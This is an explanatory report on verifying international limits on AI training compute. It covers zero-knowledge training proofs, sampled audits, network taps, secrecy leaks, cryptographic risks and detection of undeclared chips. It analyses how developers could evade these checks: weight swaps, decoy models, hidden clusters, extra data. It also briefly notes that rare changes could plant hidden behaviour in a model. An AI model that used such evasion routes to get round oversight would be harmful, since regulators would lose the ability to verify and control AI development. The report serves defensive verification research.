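Detecting a change one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many checks. The figures also apply only to a result the verifier has chosen to examine, and it won't examine most of the run.

The same formula applies to the choice of steps. If 1% of steps are false, a check of 1,000 randomly chosen steps will miss them all with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A single false step among 100,000 would go undetected 99% of the time. The paper accepts this and calls its method "detection-grade", in contrast to proofs with a negligible chance of error.

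The strong guarantee comes from an audit of a thousand full-step proofs, which would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. The paper's suggested mix costs about $326,000 but gives a weaker guarantee. It consists of 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of one layer, 100 of six consecutive layers and only ten of a full step.

If 1% of steps were false, the ten full-step checks would have a 90% chance of missing them all. The 10,000 small checks would almost certainly find a false operation if every operation in those steps was false. But a step involves about 2,600 matrix multiplications, and if the prover falsified only one in each false step, the small checks would have about a 4% chance of finding any.

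### Which deviations matter for a compute limit

A prover who alters 0.01% of the entries saves or hides almost no compute. Rare changes could matter for other purposes, such as planting a hidden behaviour in a model, but hiding a large amount of training on the declared cluster normally requires cheating in many places. An appendix to the paper considers four ways to do it:

| What the prover hides | How the verifier could notice |
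|---|---|
| Wider layers than declared | The committed weights have the wrong shape, so the prover can't open them in the declared places |
| More layers than declared | The declared last layer doesn't lead to the committed result, and the servers exchange too much data |
| More training data than declared | The inputs at some steps don't belong to the committed dataset |
| More training steps than declared | The taps record more exchanges than the declared steps would cause |

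The verifier needs surprisingly few checks to find extra data. Suppose the prover trains on α times as much data as it declared. A randomly chosen step then uses declared data with probability 1/α, so Q checks detect the cheating with probability

1 − (1/α)^Q

If the prover used twice the declared data, seven checks would detect it with a probability of over 99%. Two checks would be enough to detect ten times the declared data, while detecting an extra 10% would take 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit aimed only at a compute limit would cost between $15,000 and $25,000. This audit would consist of the genesis proof, about ten checks of input data and a count of the exchanges.

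The input check works only if the prover commits to the inputs it actually used. The prover could process the declared batch honestly, but also process an undeclared one and combine what the model learned from both. The committed inputs would pass, so the verifier would have to check the resulting weight updates, which costs more. If the prover did this at half of all steps, seven full-step checks would probably catch it, for about $100,000, provided they covered the whole batch. The paper warns that a formal analysis might uncover cases its cheap checks miss.

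A prover could also start from weights it had already trained in an undeclared run. The initial commitment fixes the starting weights but doesn't show that they are fresh random numbers. The paper leaves a proof of the weights' origin to a later version, which would need an exact public rule for generating the weights from a random seed.

The prover could instead start honestly and replace the weights halfway through. Only one step would be false, so checking 1,000 of 100,000 steps would find the swap 1% of the time. None of the four cases in the appendix covers this attack. A possible defence is to compare a small sample of weights before and after every step, since normal training changes each weight only slightly per step. The prover would need to have kept those weights or be able to reproduce them. For a compute limit, catching this kind of swap seems more important than detecting tiny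 errors in arithmetic.

### The estimated cost

For a training run that costs $100 million, the estimates are as follows:

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable training | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100s |
| Fingerprints of intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate for optimised software |
| Random challenges | $326,000 | Assumed proving speed and the suggested mix of checks |
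| Genesis proof | $1,000 | A small batch |
| Storing weights | $50,000 a year | The last 100 steps |
| Network taps | Not included | |

The zkVM can combine the proofs for different layers and steps into a single proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop could check in milliseconds. The proof would stay about the same size for larger models.

The lower end of the 2 to 10% range is probably too low for a frontier run. It is based on short sequences and excludes the taps and the possible delay from splitting matrix multiplications among chips. A simpler version of the fingerprinting software adds 1.6 to 3.3% instead of 0.5 to 1.5%. Using that version with sequences of 8,192 tokens would bring the total to between 10 and 12%, before adding the other overhead.

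The proving costs are even less certain, but they affect the total less. Checking a multiplication and addition might take 50 to 150 equations, and the assumed speed of a million equations per second on each chip may be optimistic, according to the paper. If both assumptions made the suggested mix ten times as expensive, it would still cost only 3% of the training budget. Whether the design is affordable therefore depends mainly on how much the measures slow training, provided that sampling gives enough assurance.

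The three-year forecast points to about the middle of 2029. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare it with an estimate of six to ten years for developing and deploying special verification chips. The three-year forecast depends on several teams solving different problems at the same time.

### Problems that remain

Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the process that calculates how to adjust a model's weights, for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The paper considers this the most dangerous of the 13 open problems it lists. Its first goal is a proof for a model with one million parameters, about 1/400,000 the size of Llama 3.1. If a proof at even that scale ran into a fundamental obstacle, the protocol would have to be redesigned.

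Attention is the main obstacle to fast repeatable training. Fixing the order of additions makes the backward pass of attention take 23 to 82% longer, and the slowdown grows with sequence length. The goal is a slowdown of less than 5% for sequences of at least 8,000 tokens. The checker also has to reproduce each type of chip's rounding exactly. Chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel add numbers in different orders, so each currently needs its own handwritten set of equations.

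Matching network traffic to the model's numbers is hard because Nvidia's communication software cuts large arrays into pieces, and the layout depends on its settings. The software also often sends partial sums that appear in neither the original data nor the final result. Nvidia could add a mode with a documented layout, or others could maintain a modified version of the software. Alternatively, a small program between the software and the network card could send the tap a copy of the data in a standard format. Until one of these exists, the verifier can collect the traffic hashes but can't reliably connect them to the prover's claims.

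A faulty chip may also occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error. The paper estimates that this happens once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or 100 to 1,000 times in a run of ten million chip-hours. A verifier that treated every mismatch as cheating would eventually accuse an honest company, but excusing them all would let a dishonest company blame its cheating on chip errors. The parties would have to agree on how many errors are normal and what patterns look suspicious.

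The restriction to dense models is serious because many leading models are mixtures of experts. These route each token to particular experts as they run, so the specification can't fix the route in advance. The prover would also have to commit to every routing choice and prove that it was correct, which requires a rule for ties. The computation needed for the proof would depend mainly on the number of active parameters, so a proof for a trillion-parameter mixture of experts could still take less computation than one for a dense model of that size.

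Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, poses a different problem because the training data doesn't exist when the run begins. The prover would have to commit to the random seeds used to generate the answers and show that the model produced those answers. If another model assigns the rewards, that model's training may need its own proof. The paper suggests starting with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can often decide whether an answer is correct.

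Training across several data centers makes the taps harder to manage, because different companies or countries may control the connections. The verifier would have to combine records from taps with different clocks and delays, and could no longer assume it could observe every link. All three extensions are necessary for a general compute limit, because a developer could otherwise avoid the check by choosing a kind of training it doesn't cover.

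### Follow-up work and rival designs

No working prototype of the full protocol appears to have been published by early December. One of the paper's authors has received funding of about $8,000 a month to continue the theoretical work, according to Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026). A separate team is to build and test prototypes, starting with limits on pretraining compute. According to the application, the project would most likely fail by finding only protocols that are secure but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack.

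The closest alternative is to rerun samples of the training instead of proving them. In *OVIG* (2026), the provider commits to the starting model, the data and the training rules, and a committee later replays parts of the run. Replaying a step takes about as much computing as the original step and avoids the extra computing a zero-knowledge proof requires. But the committee needs access to the model and data, which a company might grant to a trusted auditor but probably not to a rival government.

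Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* tries to solve this by replaying samples of the work in a sealed facility inside the prover's data center. The prover and verifier each bring computers they trust. Both sets repeat the work and compare the results, and only an agreed verdict leaves the facility. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup if they become practical. Cankaya wants to assemble the system from existing parts within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. The system would need guards and regular inspections, and the prover would have to be confident that no secrets could leak from the facility.

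The two designs also put their taps in different places. Peigné-Lefebvre's taps monitor the links over which servers exchange numbers during training. Cankaya's taps monitor the slower links that carry requests, answers and files, because these are cheaper to tap and their contents are easier to interpret. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the taps cover every wire between a cluster and the outside world. That would help against a prover who brings in weights from elsewhere, but not if the weights were already stored inside the cluster.

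The prover may worry that the taps will be used to steal its data. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests splitting the light in the tap's outgoing cable so that the prover receives a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier. The prover can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

Cankaya also doubts that total training compute is worth verifying by itself. Knowing the total reveals little about which models people use or what they use them for, so he wants evidence that can identify every individual workload. This evidence would support many rules besides a compute limit, but collecting it would require much more monitoring. A treaty that only restricts the size of training runs might not need it.

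Other designs try to show that a cluster isn't being used for frontier training at all. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* looks for a property that ordinary use of finished models has and frontier training lacks. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* would require the prover to show that permitted computations can predict randomly chosen outputs. The better the predictions, the less room the outputs have to carry the results of secret work. A simpler option is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, which slows training much more than it slows answering questions. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits distinguished training from answering questions. These methods could help enforce a ban on training in certain data centers, but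 they wouldn't show whether a permitted run stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

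## What a verifier learns and what stays secret

A verifier can check how much compute a declared training run used without seeing the model's weights, data or code, but it will usually learn roughly how large the model is, how many chips trained it and when. A company may not mind, since regulators often ask for some of this information anyway, but a government may want to keep it secret. So far researchers have tested these private checks only on small training runs, and for frontier runs the checks exist only as designs.

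### What developers and states want to hide

The weights are a developer's most valuable secret, because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying for its training. The training data may include private records or licensed works. A rival could also learn a lot from the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) and training methods such as the mix of data. Cloud companies want to keep their customers' names secret.

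States also worry about revealing their total computing capacity, because it shows how quickly they could train a large model if they abandoned an agreement. They want to keep the purpose of military work secret, and sometimes its existence.

The table shows what the verifier sees if each method works as intended. The zero-knowledge column describes the sampled protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and the neutral-cluster column describes Cankaya's sealed facility.

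| Secret | Sealed hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-running samples on a neutral cluster | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash | A hash | A hash | Nothing if inspectors only count chips, possibly everything if they may search the machines |
| Training data | A hash | A hash | A hash | The same |
| Architecture | Nothing, if the measuring program reports only pass or fail | Number of layers and rough size | What the parties agreed to disclose | Hints from the cluster's layout, or full details from the code |
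| Training methods | A hash of the software | Length and schedule of training, some settings | What the parties agreed to disclose | Full details if inspectors may read the code |
| Customers | The renter's name, if the bundle includes it | Nothing | What the parties agreed to disclose | Names in contracts and records |
| Total capacity | Number and types of declared chips | Rough size of the cluster, from the network taps | Rough size of the cluster, from the network taps | Number of chips at the site |
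| Purpose of military work | Nothing direct | Nothing direct | What the parties agreed to disclose | Clues from the staff and surroundings |

The methods also differ in how secrets could escape. With attestation, the prover has to trust that the chip has no back door. In Cankaya's facility, the weights and data enter a room with computers that the verifier partly supplied, so he wants confidential data never to leave the site, even when encrypted. The verifier's sensors would monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds but could send out only an alarm. Inspectors can remember what they saw, so he suggests that the prover insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

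### What leaks around a zero-knowledge proof

Zero knowledge protects a proof's contents but not the circumstances in which the prover makes it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that outsiders could infer only the model's number of layers and approximate scale. But an appendix to their paper lists more public information, including some training settings, the length and schedule of the run, the hashes from the network taps, the sizes of the proofs and the verdict.

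Some of these facts reveal a lot after a little arithmetic. The prover publishes six fingerprints per layer at every step, so a verifier who counts 756 of them knows that the model has 126 layers. If the verifier also learns that 100 saved copies of the weights take up 81 terabytes, and that each weight takes two bytes, it can work out the number of parameters:

81 × 10^12 ÷ 100 ÷ 2 = 405 billion

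The running total of operations is also public in this design. Suppose Northfield reports a total that grows by 6 × 10^18 FLOP at each step. A verifier who guesses that each step covers 10 million tokens can reverse the usual formula:

N = 6 × 10^18 ÷ (6 × 10^7) = 10^11 parameters

Hashes can also reveal information about a company's data. If the same dataset hash appears in two runs, a verifier can tell that the company reused the dataset, and if the hash matches that of a public dataset, the verifier can identify it. Adding fresh random characters to the data each time before hashing prevents both.

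The network taps create a similar risk, because a verifier could guess what the servers sent and hash the guess to check it. The appendix therefore has the tap mix a secret key into each hash. The verifier must not know this key, even though it owns the tap in the strongest version of the design. The paper assumes someone keeps the key safe, and it leaves unsolved the problem of a tap that is compromised or colludes with the prover.

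The paper's secrecy claim covers proofs made one after another in a single audit session. It doesn't cover simultaneous audits or side channels such as power use and response times. For example, a large layer may take longer to prove than a small one, and a gap in the records may reveal that the run crashed.

Repeated questions can reveal secret information even if every proof is perfect. Suppose a regulator knows that a run used between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and can ask, as many times as it likes, whether the total is below a figure it chooses. Each answer can halve the remaining range (on a logarithmic scale), so eight answers would narrow the total to within about 1%.

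### How to reveal less, and what that costs

The simplest defence is to fix a few coarse thresholds in advance, such as 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and allow one question about each. The verifier then can't tell a run just below a threshold from one far below it. It also can't work out the total compute of several runs, since five models that each used less than 10^25 FLOP could together have used almost 5 × 10^25. If the rule limits a company's total, the prover could commit to the figure for each run and prove that the hidden figures add up to less than the cap.

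The running total could stay hidden in the same way, with a proof at each step that it is still below the limit. But the verifier could then no longer cross-check by multiplying the operations per step by the number of steps the taps recorded. It would also find it harder to tell whether the declared work accounts for all of the chips' time.

A fixed reporting schedule hides when the work happens. The prover could send a report of the same size every Monday, even in weeks without any training, and answer every challenge at the same deadline however long the proof took. But this delays detection. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 B200s would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 31 hours, so a weekly report might arrive days after a violation. The parties also have to treat a late answer as a failure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rule out drawing a new sample in that case, because a dishonest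 prover could otherwise ignore any challenge it didn't like.

With selective disclosure, the prover commits to several claims before training and later opens to each authority only the claims it may see. Northfield might commit to a compute limit, a maximum number of steps and the absence of reinforcement learning, then show a compute regulator only the limit. Each claim needs its own random characters to protect the claims that stay closed. The regulator can't later demand a claim that Northfield never committed to, so the rule has to list the required claims from the start.

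Errors complicate all these arrangements. A faulty chip can make an honest prover fail a check, and the verifier will then want to see more. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on stages of further disclosure, ending in a finding of either a technical fault or cheating. Without this agreement, a hostile verifier could use false alarms to extract secrets.

### Checking a specification that the verifier can't read

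The specification in the sampled protocol is private, so the prover might write one that describes a different computation or understates the number of operations. Xia and colleagues point out that a valid proof certifies only the relation encoded in it.

The verifier can, however, read the public program that checks the specification. This program calculates the number of operations from the declared dimensions, so the prover doesn't supply its own count. Multiplying a matrix of 2,048 × 16,384 numbers by one of 16,384 × 16,384 takes

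2 × 2,048 × 16,384 × 16,384 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP

Declaring half as many columns for the second matrix would halve the count, but the committed weights would no longer fit the declared shape. The genesis proof adds evidence that the specification describes real training, because the prover has to follow that specification for one full step.

The parties still have to agree on what the program counts, such as whether it includes the arithmetic that adjusts the weights or the values that the chips calculate twice to save memory. Both sides can test the program on small invented models whose totals they have worked out by hand.

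None of this shows that the declared run produced the model the company actually uses. A company could declare a small decoy model and train its real one elsewhere. A zkLLMPoT-style proof of the finished model's score would rule out a decoy that performs badly. Checking that the company's public answers come from the committed weights would also help, but it would not reveal a good model kept for internal use.

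The public program also makes developers give up some secrecy, because it can check only the operations it supports. A company that invents a new type of layer has to ask someone to extend the program, which tells others that the layer exists. Attestation has a similar problem because somebody has to review the measuring program, but a company can keep that program short and publish it while its training code stays private.

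### How long the cryptography has to last

A treaty might last for decades, and the cryptography behind its evidence could fail in that time. If someone breaks a signature scheme, they can forge new records. Old records remain good evidence if the verifier can show that it received them before the break. Secrets are harder to protect after a break. The sampled protocol's secrecy claim covers only a verifier with limited computing power, so a state could store today's proofs and try to extract information from them later. By then a company's old weights may be worth little, but details of military work could still be sensitive.

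The evidence rests on several kinds of mathematics:

| Part of the evidence | Rests on | What a break could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation signatures of the H100 and Intel's TDX | Elliptic curves | Forging reports from chips |
| zkLLM and VeriLoRA | Elliptic curves | Proving false statements |
| FlashProve and the core of the sampled protocol | Hash functions | Proving false statements |
| Groth16, an optional outer layer for the sampled protocol | Elliptic curves | Proving false statements |
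| Fingerprints of data and weights | Hash functions | Changing data after committing to it |
| ML-DSA, a US post-quantum signature standard | Structured lattices | Forging records signed with it |
| SLH-DSA, another such standard | Hash functions | Forging records signed with it |

Post-quantum schemes, unlike elliptic-curve ones, are meant to withstand large quantum computers. Xia and colleagues call hash-based proof systems "plausibly post-quantum" and lattice-based ones an emerging alternative. Lattice-based schemes rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions.

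The sampled protocol uses the hash function Poseidon for most of its fingerprints because proving them takes little computation, but cryptographers have studied Poseidon for much less time than SHA-256. The Groth16 proof system makes proofs very short but brings back the dependence on elliptic curves. It also needs public parameters, and anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create those parameters could forge proofs. Rival states could create the parameters together, which would prevent such forgery as long as at least one state destroyed its share of the secret numbers.

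### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic, 2026). They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

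Two days earlier, NIST (2026) had said it remained confident in those standards and urged organisations to speed up the transition. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST was apparently assessing Anthropic's published work on lattices, not the secret findings. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the secret discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. The Centre saw no immediate threat and kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

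It is unclear from these statements whether the signatures on AI chips are affected, so a designer who has to choose now should prefer the post-quantum standards for new evidence and treat older public-key schemes as uncertain. The assurance about the standards is also mildly encouraging for hash-based proofs, since the standards use hash functions, but none of the statements covers proof systems.

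The secrecy is a particular problem for a treaty between rivals. The US government and two American companies know which algorithms are weak, and a Chinese inspector presumably doesn't, so the inspector would have to wonder whether the American side could forge an attestation. If a mathematical attack revealed the chips' signing keys, the owner could forge reports for thousands of chips without opening any of them, so a search for physical tampering would find nothing.

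Replacing the signatures may be slow because Nvidia builds each chip's identity key into the hardware. Until new chips arrive, the verifier can hash each batch of reports on receipt and sign the hash with a post-quantum scheme. This would stop people from backdating forged reports, but not from forging new ones.

New attacks can weaken post-quantum schemes too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that this attack needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The group expects the attack to improve,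 and recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that schemes can be replaced quickly. For a compute attestation bundle, the verifier could sign each batch with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both.

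## Detecting compute that was never declared

Suppose Northfield, the invented company from the sample bundle, proves beyond doubt that it trained N-7 with less than 10^25 FLOP on 2,048 chips in Rotterdam. This still wouldn't show that Northfield had declared all its compute, because the proof would be just as valid if the company had also trained a much larger model elsewhere in the same month.

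Compute accounting is an indirect way to check for secret runs. The verifier lists all the relevant chips and tries to assign every hour of their time to a use that the owner has declared and the rule permits. If the time left over is too short for a forbidden run, no such run can have taken place on those chips.

Baker and colleagues break this down into four checks, starting from the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examines nuclear declarations:

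- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work obeys the rule.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- No large group of chips is missing from the declarations.

Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs mainly help with the first two of the four checks. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so strengthening the others adds little. Some rules need fewer checks. For example, a cap on the number of chips a country owns requires only the last one, because it doesn't matter what the chips do.

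### How large a gap is tolerable

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 H100s and inspectors can't account for 2% of them. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the 2,000 missing chips perform

2,000 × 0.4 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 7.9 × 10^17 operations per second

and reach the European threshold after

10^25 ÷ (7.9 × 10^17) ≈ 12.6 million seconds ≈ 146 days

The same chips would need four years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 15 days to reach 10^24. Whether a registry that is 98% complete is good enough therefore depends on the limit. The table shows how many missing H100s could reach each limit within a year:

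| Limit on a training run | Missing H100s that reach it in a year | Share of 100,000 chips | Share of 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.08% | 0.0004% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.8% | 0.004% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 8% | 0.04% |

Half as many chips would be enough with 8-bit numbers. The last column uses the number of H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A worldwide registry with a 1% error, which would be excellent in most national statistics, would miss 200,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The tolerable gap also shrinks as algorithms improve. If governments cut a limit of 10^25 FLOP by two-thirds each year to keep up, the 800 chips would fall to about 270 after one year and 90 after two.

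Unexplained hours on declared chips can supply undeclared compute, just as missing chips can. In a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million of them, or 0.8%. If a verifier tolerated 0.5% of chips missing and 0.5% of hours unexplained, either gap alone would be too small for that run, but together they would leave enough for 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half of what would be dangerous.

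### Following chips from the factory

Verifiers could look for secret data centers or track the chips that would go into them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend concentrating on the chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which contain AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced of these chips. Verifiers could count the chips leaving these factories to get a total without relying on owners to report honestly.

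*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a registry that would record every transfer of each uniquely numbered chip, from the factory through packaging and shipping to the final owner. If chips disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible for them. Owners would report resales and broken chips, and an unusually large loss would lead to an investigation.

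Malaysia's request to Washington for importers' names showed that current records are far from this standard. Sales records also record only the sale to the buyer, so they miss chips the buyer later passes on.

Inspectors can check the registry by picking serial numbers at random and looking for those chips. If 2% of the registered chips are no longer where they should be, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling from the registry can't detect chips that were never registered, so it can't replace the count at the factory.

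Cameras and guarded exits can show that no chips leave a facility between inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of facilities to make this affordable. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely. MIRI's later draft treaty likewise confines larger clusters to declared facilities. But by the table's arithmetic, 80 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP per run within a year, and a cluster that small would be hard to locate.

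### Power and satellite data

Large data centers are hard to hide because satellite images can show their construction, cooling equipment and power lines. But 2,000 H100s need only about 3 megawatts including cooling, as much as many ordinary industrial sites. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from others, and say it may be difficult even to tell a data center from another industrial building. They think searching for buildings might work if the only sites that mattered had more than about 50,000 chips.

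Electricity records have the same weakness at small scale, since a grid operator sees how much power a site uses but not what it uses the power for. Both kinds of data are still useful for choosing where to send inspectors. Baker and colleagues class satellite images, financial audits and public information as supplements, because none of them is enough on its own for any of the four checks.

### Accounting for hours at a data center

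At a declared site, electricity meters on each server can show how many hours the chips were active. The number of operations they performed is much harder to determine, because chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have optimised it.

Northfield's run used 1,867,776 chip-hours, which allow at most 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. Training N-7 took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of that. If the verifier thinks a skilled team could have reached 50%, the chips might have done 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference of 1.6 × 10^24 could be honest inefficiency or a second model. A second model that size would be well below a limit of 10^25 FLOP but would exceed a limit of 10^24.

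Honest developers also calculate some values twice to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier who counted only hardware operations would find a third of them unexplained. Baker and colleagues consider several remedies, such as agreeing on a maximum ratio between the two counts or helping inefficient companies reach the efficiency the verifier assumes. The second remedy would also lower the companies' power bills, but it would transfer some technology to them.

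Inspectors could also learn what permitted work looks like. An inspector reads the code once while sensors record the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards the inspector monitors only the sensors, and asks to see the code again if the pattern changes. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in under two years, but were unsure how stable the patterns would be. A company that changes its software every week might have to show its code just as often.

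### Shavit's sampled inspections

Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed the scheme that many later designs build on. Each chip's firmware would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and record a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, check them for tampering and ask the owner for the transcript of the training run that produced each recorded hash.

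The number of inspections depends on how many chips a forbidden run must use. Shavit calculates that a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would occupy 314 H100s for a year at full speed. If the owner has 100,000, a random inspection finds one of the 314, with a hash already recorded, about 0.3% of the time. After 771 inspections, the chance of having found at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^771 ≈ 90%

For a run the size of GPT-3's, about a thirtieth as large, he gets 24,300 inspections a year, covering almost a quarter of all the chips. These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit, because a hash from the permitted first part of a run isn't evidence of a violation.

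Shavit also estimated that if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world's stock of chips has probably grown past this level, so more inspectors would be needed, but their cost would still be tiny compared with that of the chips.

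To check a transcript without reading it, the two sides would use a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both trust and that has no outside connection. The owner would load the transcript there, and the cluster would repeat a few short stretches of training to see whether they lead from one set of saved weights to the next, then release only the verdict. The neutral cluster in later proposals, including Cankaya's sealed facility, comes from this idea.

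Shavit left the hardest part unsolved. Researchers had already found ways to fool the early tests for false transcripts, and a chip owner who knows the true transcript and can use extra computing power is harder to catch than the opponents those tests were designed to catch. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which produces no model weights to record. Until someone finds a reliable way to recognise such work, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor.

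### People who know

A secret training run needs staff, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. The real chances aren't independent, because a state would pick loyal people and watch them. The number of people needed will also fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, although someone still has to build and maintain the data centers.

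A state could also stop its citizens from contacting a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employers regularly send staff to an office that the verifier guards, for visits of equal length, so that nobody can tell who reported something. At the office, staff could also look at declarations about their own work. An engineer who knows nothing of a violation may still notice that the declared purpose of a cluster is wrong.

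### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. Each is meant to cover all four checks by itself, so that the others provide backup:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work or refuse forbidden work | Unsolved technical problems; existing chips may need replacing |
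| Network taps | Separate devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total work, and trusted computers re-run samples | Could be added to existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to implement, but effectiveness unclear |
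| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Simple, with precedents, but effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Has precedents and may not need the other side's cooperation, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues judge that the three technical layers could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Verifying an agreement signed soon would therefore depend mostly on people.

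Also, only some of the six layers work against hidden chips. Taps and sensors monitor only the machines to which inspectors have attached them, so they can't detect a cluster that nobody declared. The remaining technical options are tracking chips from the factory and locks that stop an unlicensed chip from working. Locks would be very effective on new chips, but first someone has to supervise every factory and find the older chips that have no locks.

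Scher and Thiergart's survey rates mechanisms one at a time:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Estimated time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips at declared sites | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored entrances and exits | High | Under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
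| Re-running samples | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Medium | 2–5 years |

A high rating means that governments could set up a mechanism, not that it would catch a violation. Satellites are rated highly even though AI data centers are hard to recognise in their images. The survey also assumes strong political will and argues that access can often replace technology. For example, inspectors who are allowed to read all the code don't need a sophisticated sensor to recognise training. Two years after the survey was published, there still seems to be no international chip registry, so the obstacle to the simplest mechanisms is probably political.

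### Cankaya's system and the case against totals

In 2026, Cankaya published a system of network taps and sealed facilities for rival states that have no chips they both trust. He recommends putting at least three sets of computers in each facility, one trusted by the first side, one by the second and one by a third party.

He assumes that a cheating state wants to stay in the agreement and must therefore avoid being caught even once, which makes random sampling powerful. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of a year's chip time allows about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below a limit of 10^25. With 20 million chips, the same 0.1% would pass that limit in about 15 days. Verifiers would therefore need many more checks to support a strong claim about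 the whole world than about one site.

An optional test looks for weights that were already inside a cluster when monitoring began, which the taps would miss. The verifier fills the machines' memory and disks with random data, then asks for random pieces of it and times the answers. A machine that had kept a hidden model would not have room for all the random data. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has shown whether a verifier can tell from the timing if an answer came from a server's own memory or its neighbour's.

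Cankaya's doubts about training FLOP totals come from the rules he has in mind, which might allow only approved models, ban uses such as fraud and deception campaigns, or require models to reason in readable text. An approved model performs much the same operations whether it is answering customers or writing fraudulent emails, so a verifier cannot tell the two apart from a FLOP total. Even a plain cap on training runs requires some evidence about other workloads, because the verifier has to account for the chips' remaining hours. This evidence can be much coarser than the record of every workload that Cankaya wants, and limits on the bandwidth between small groups of chips might be enough.

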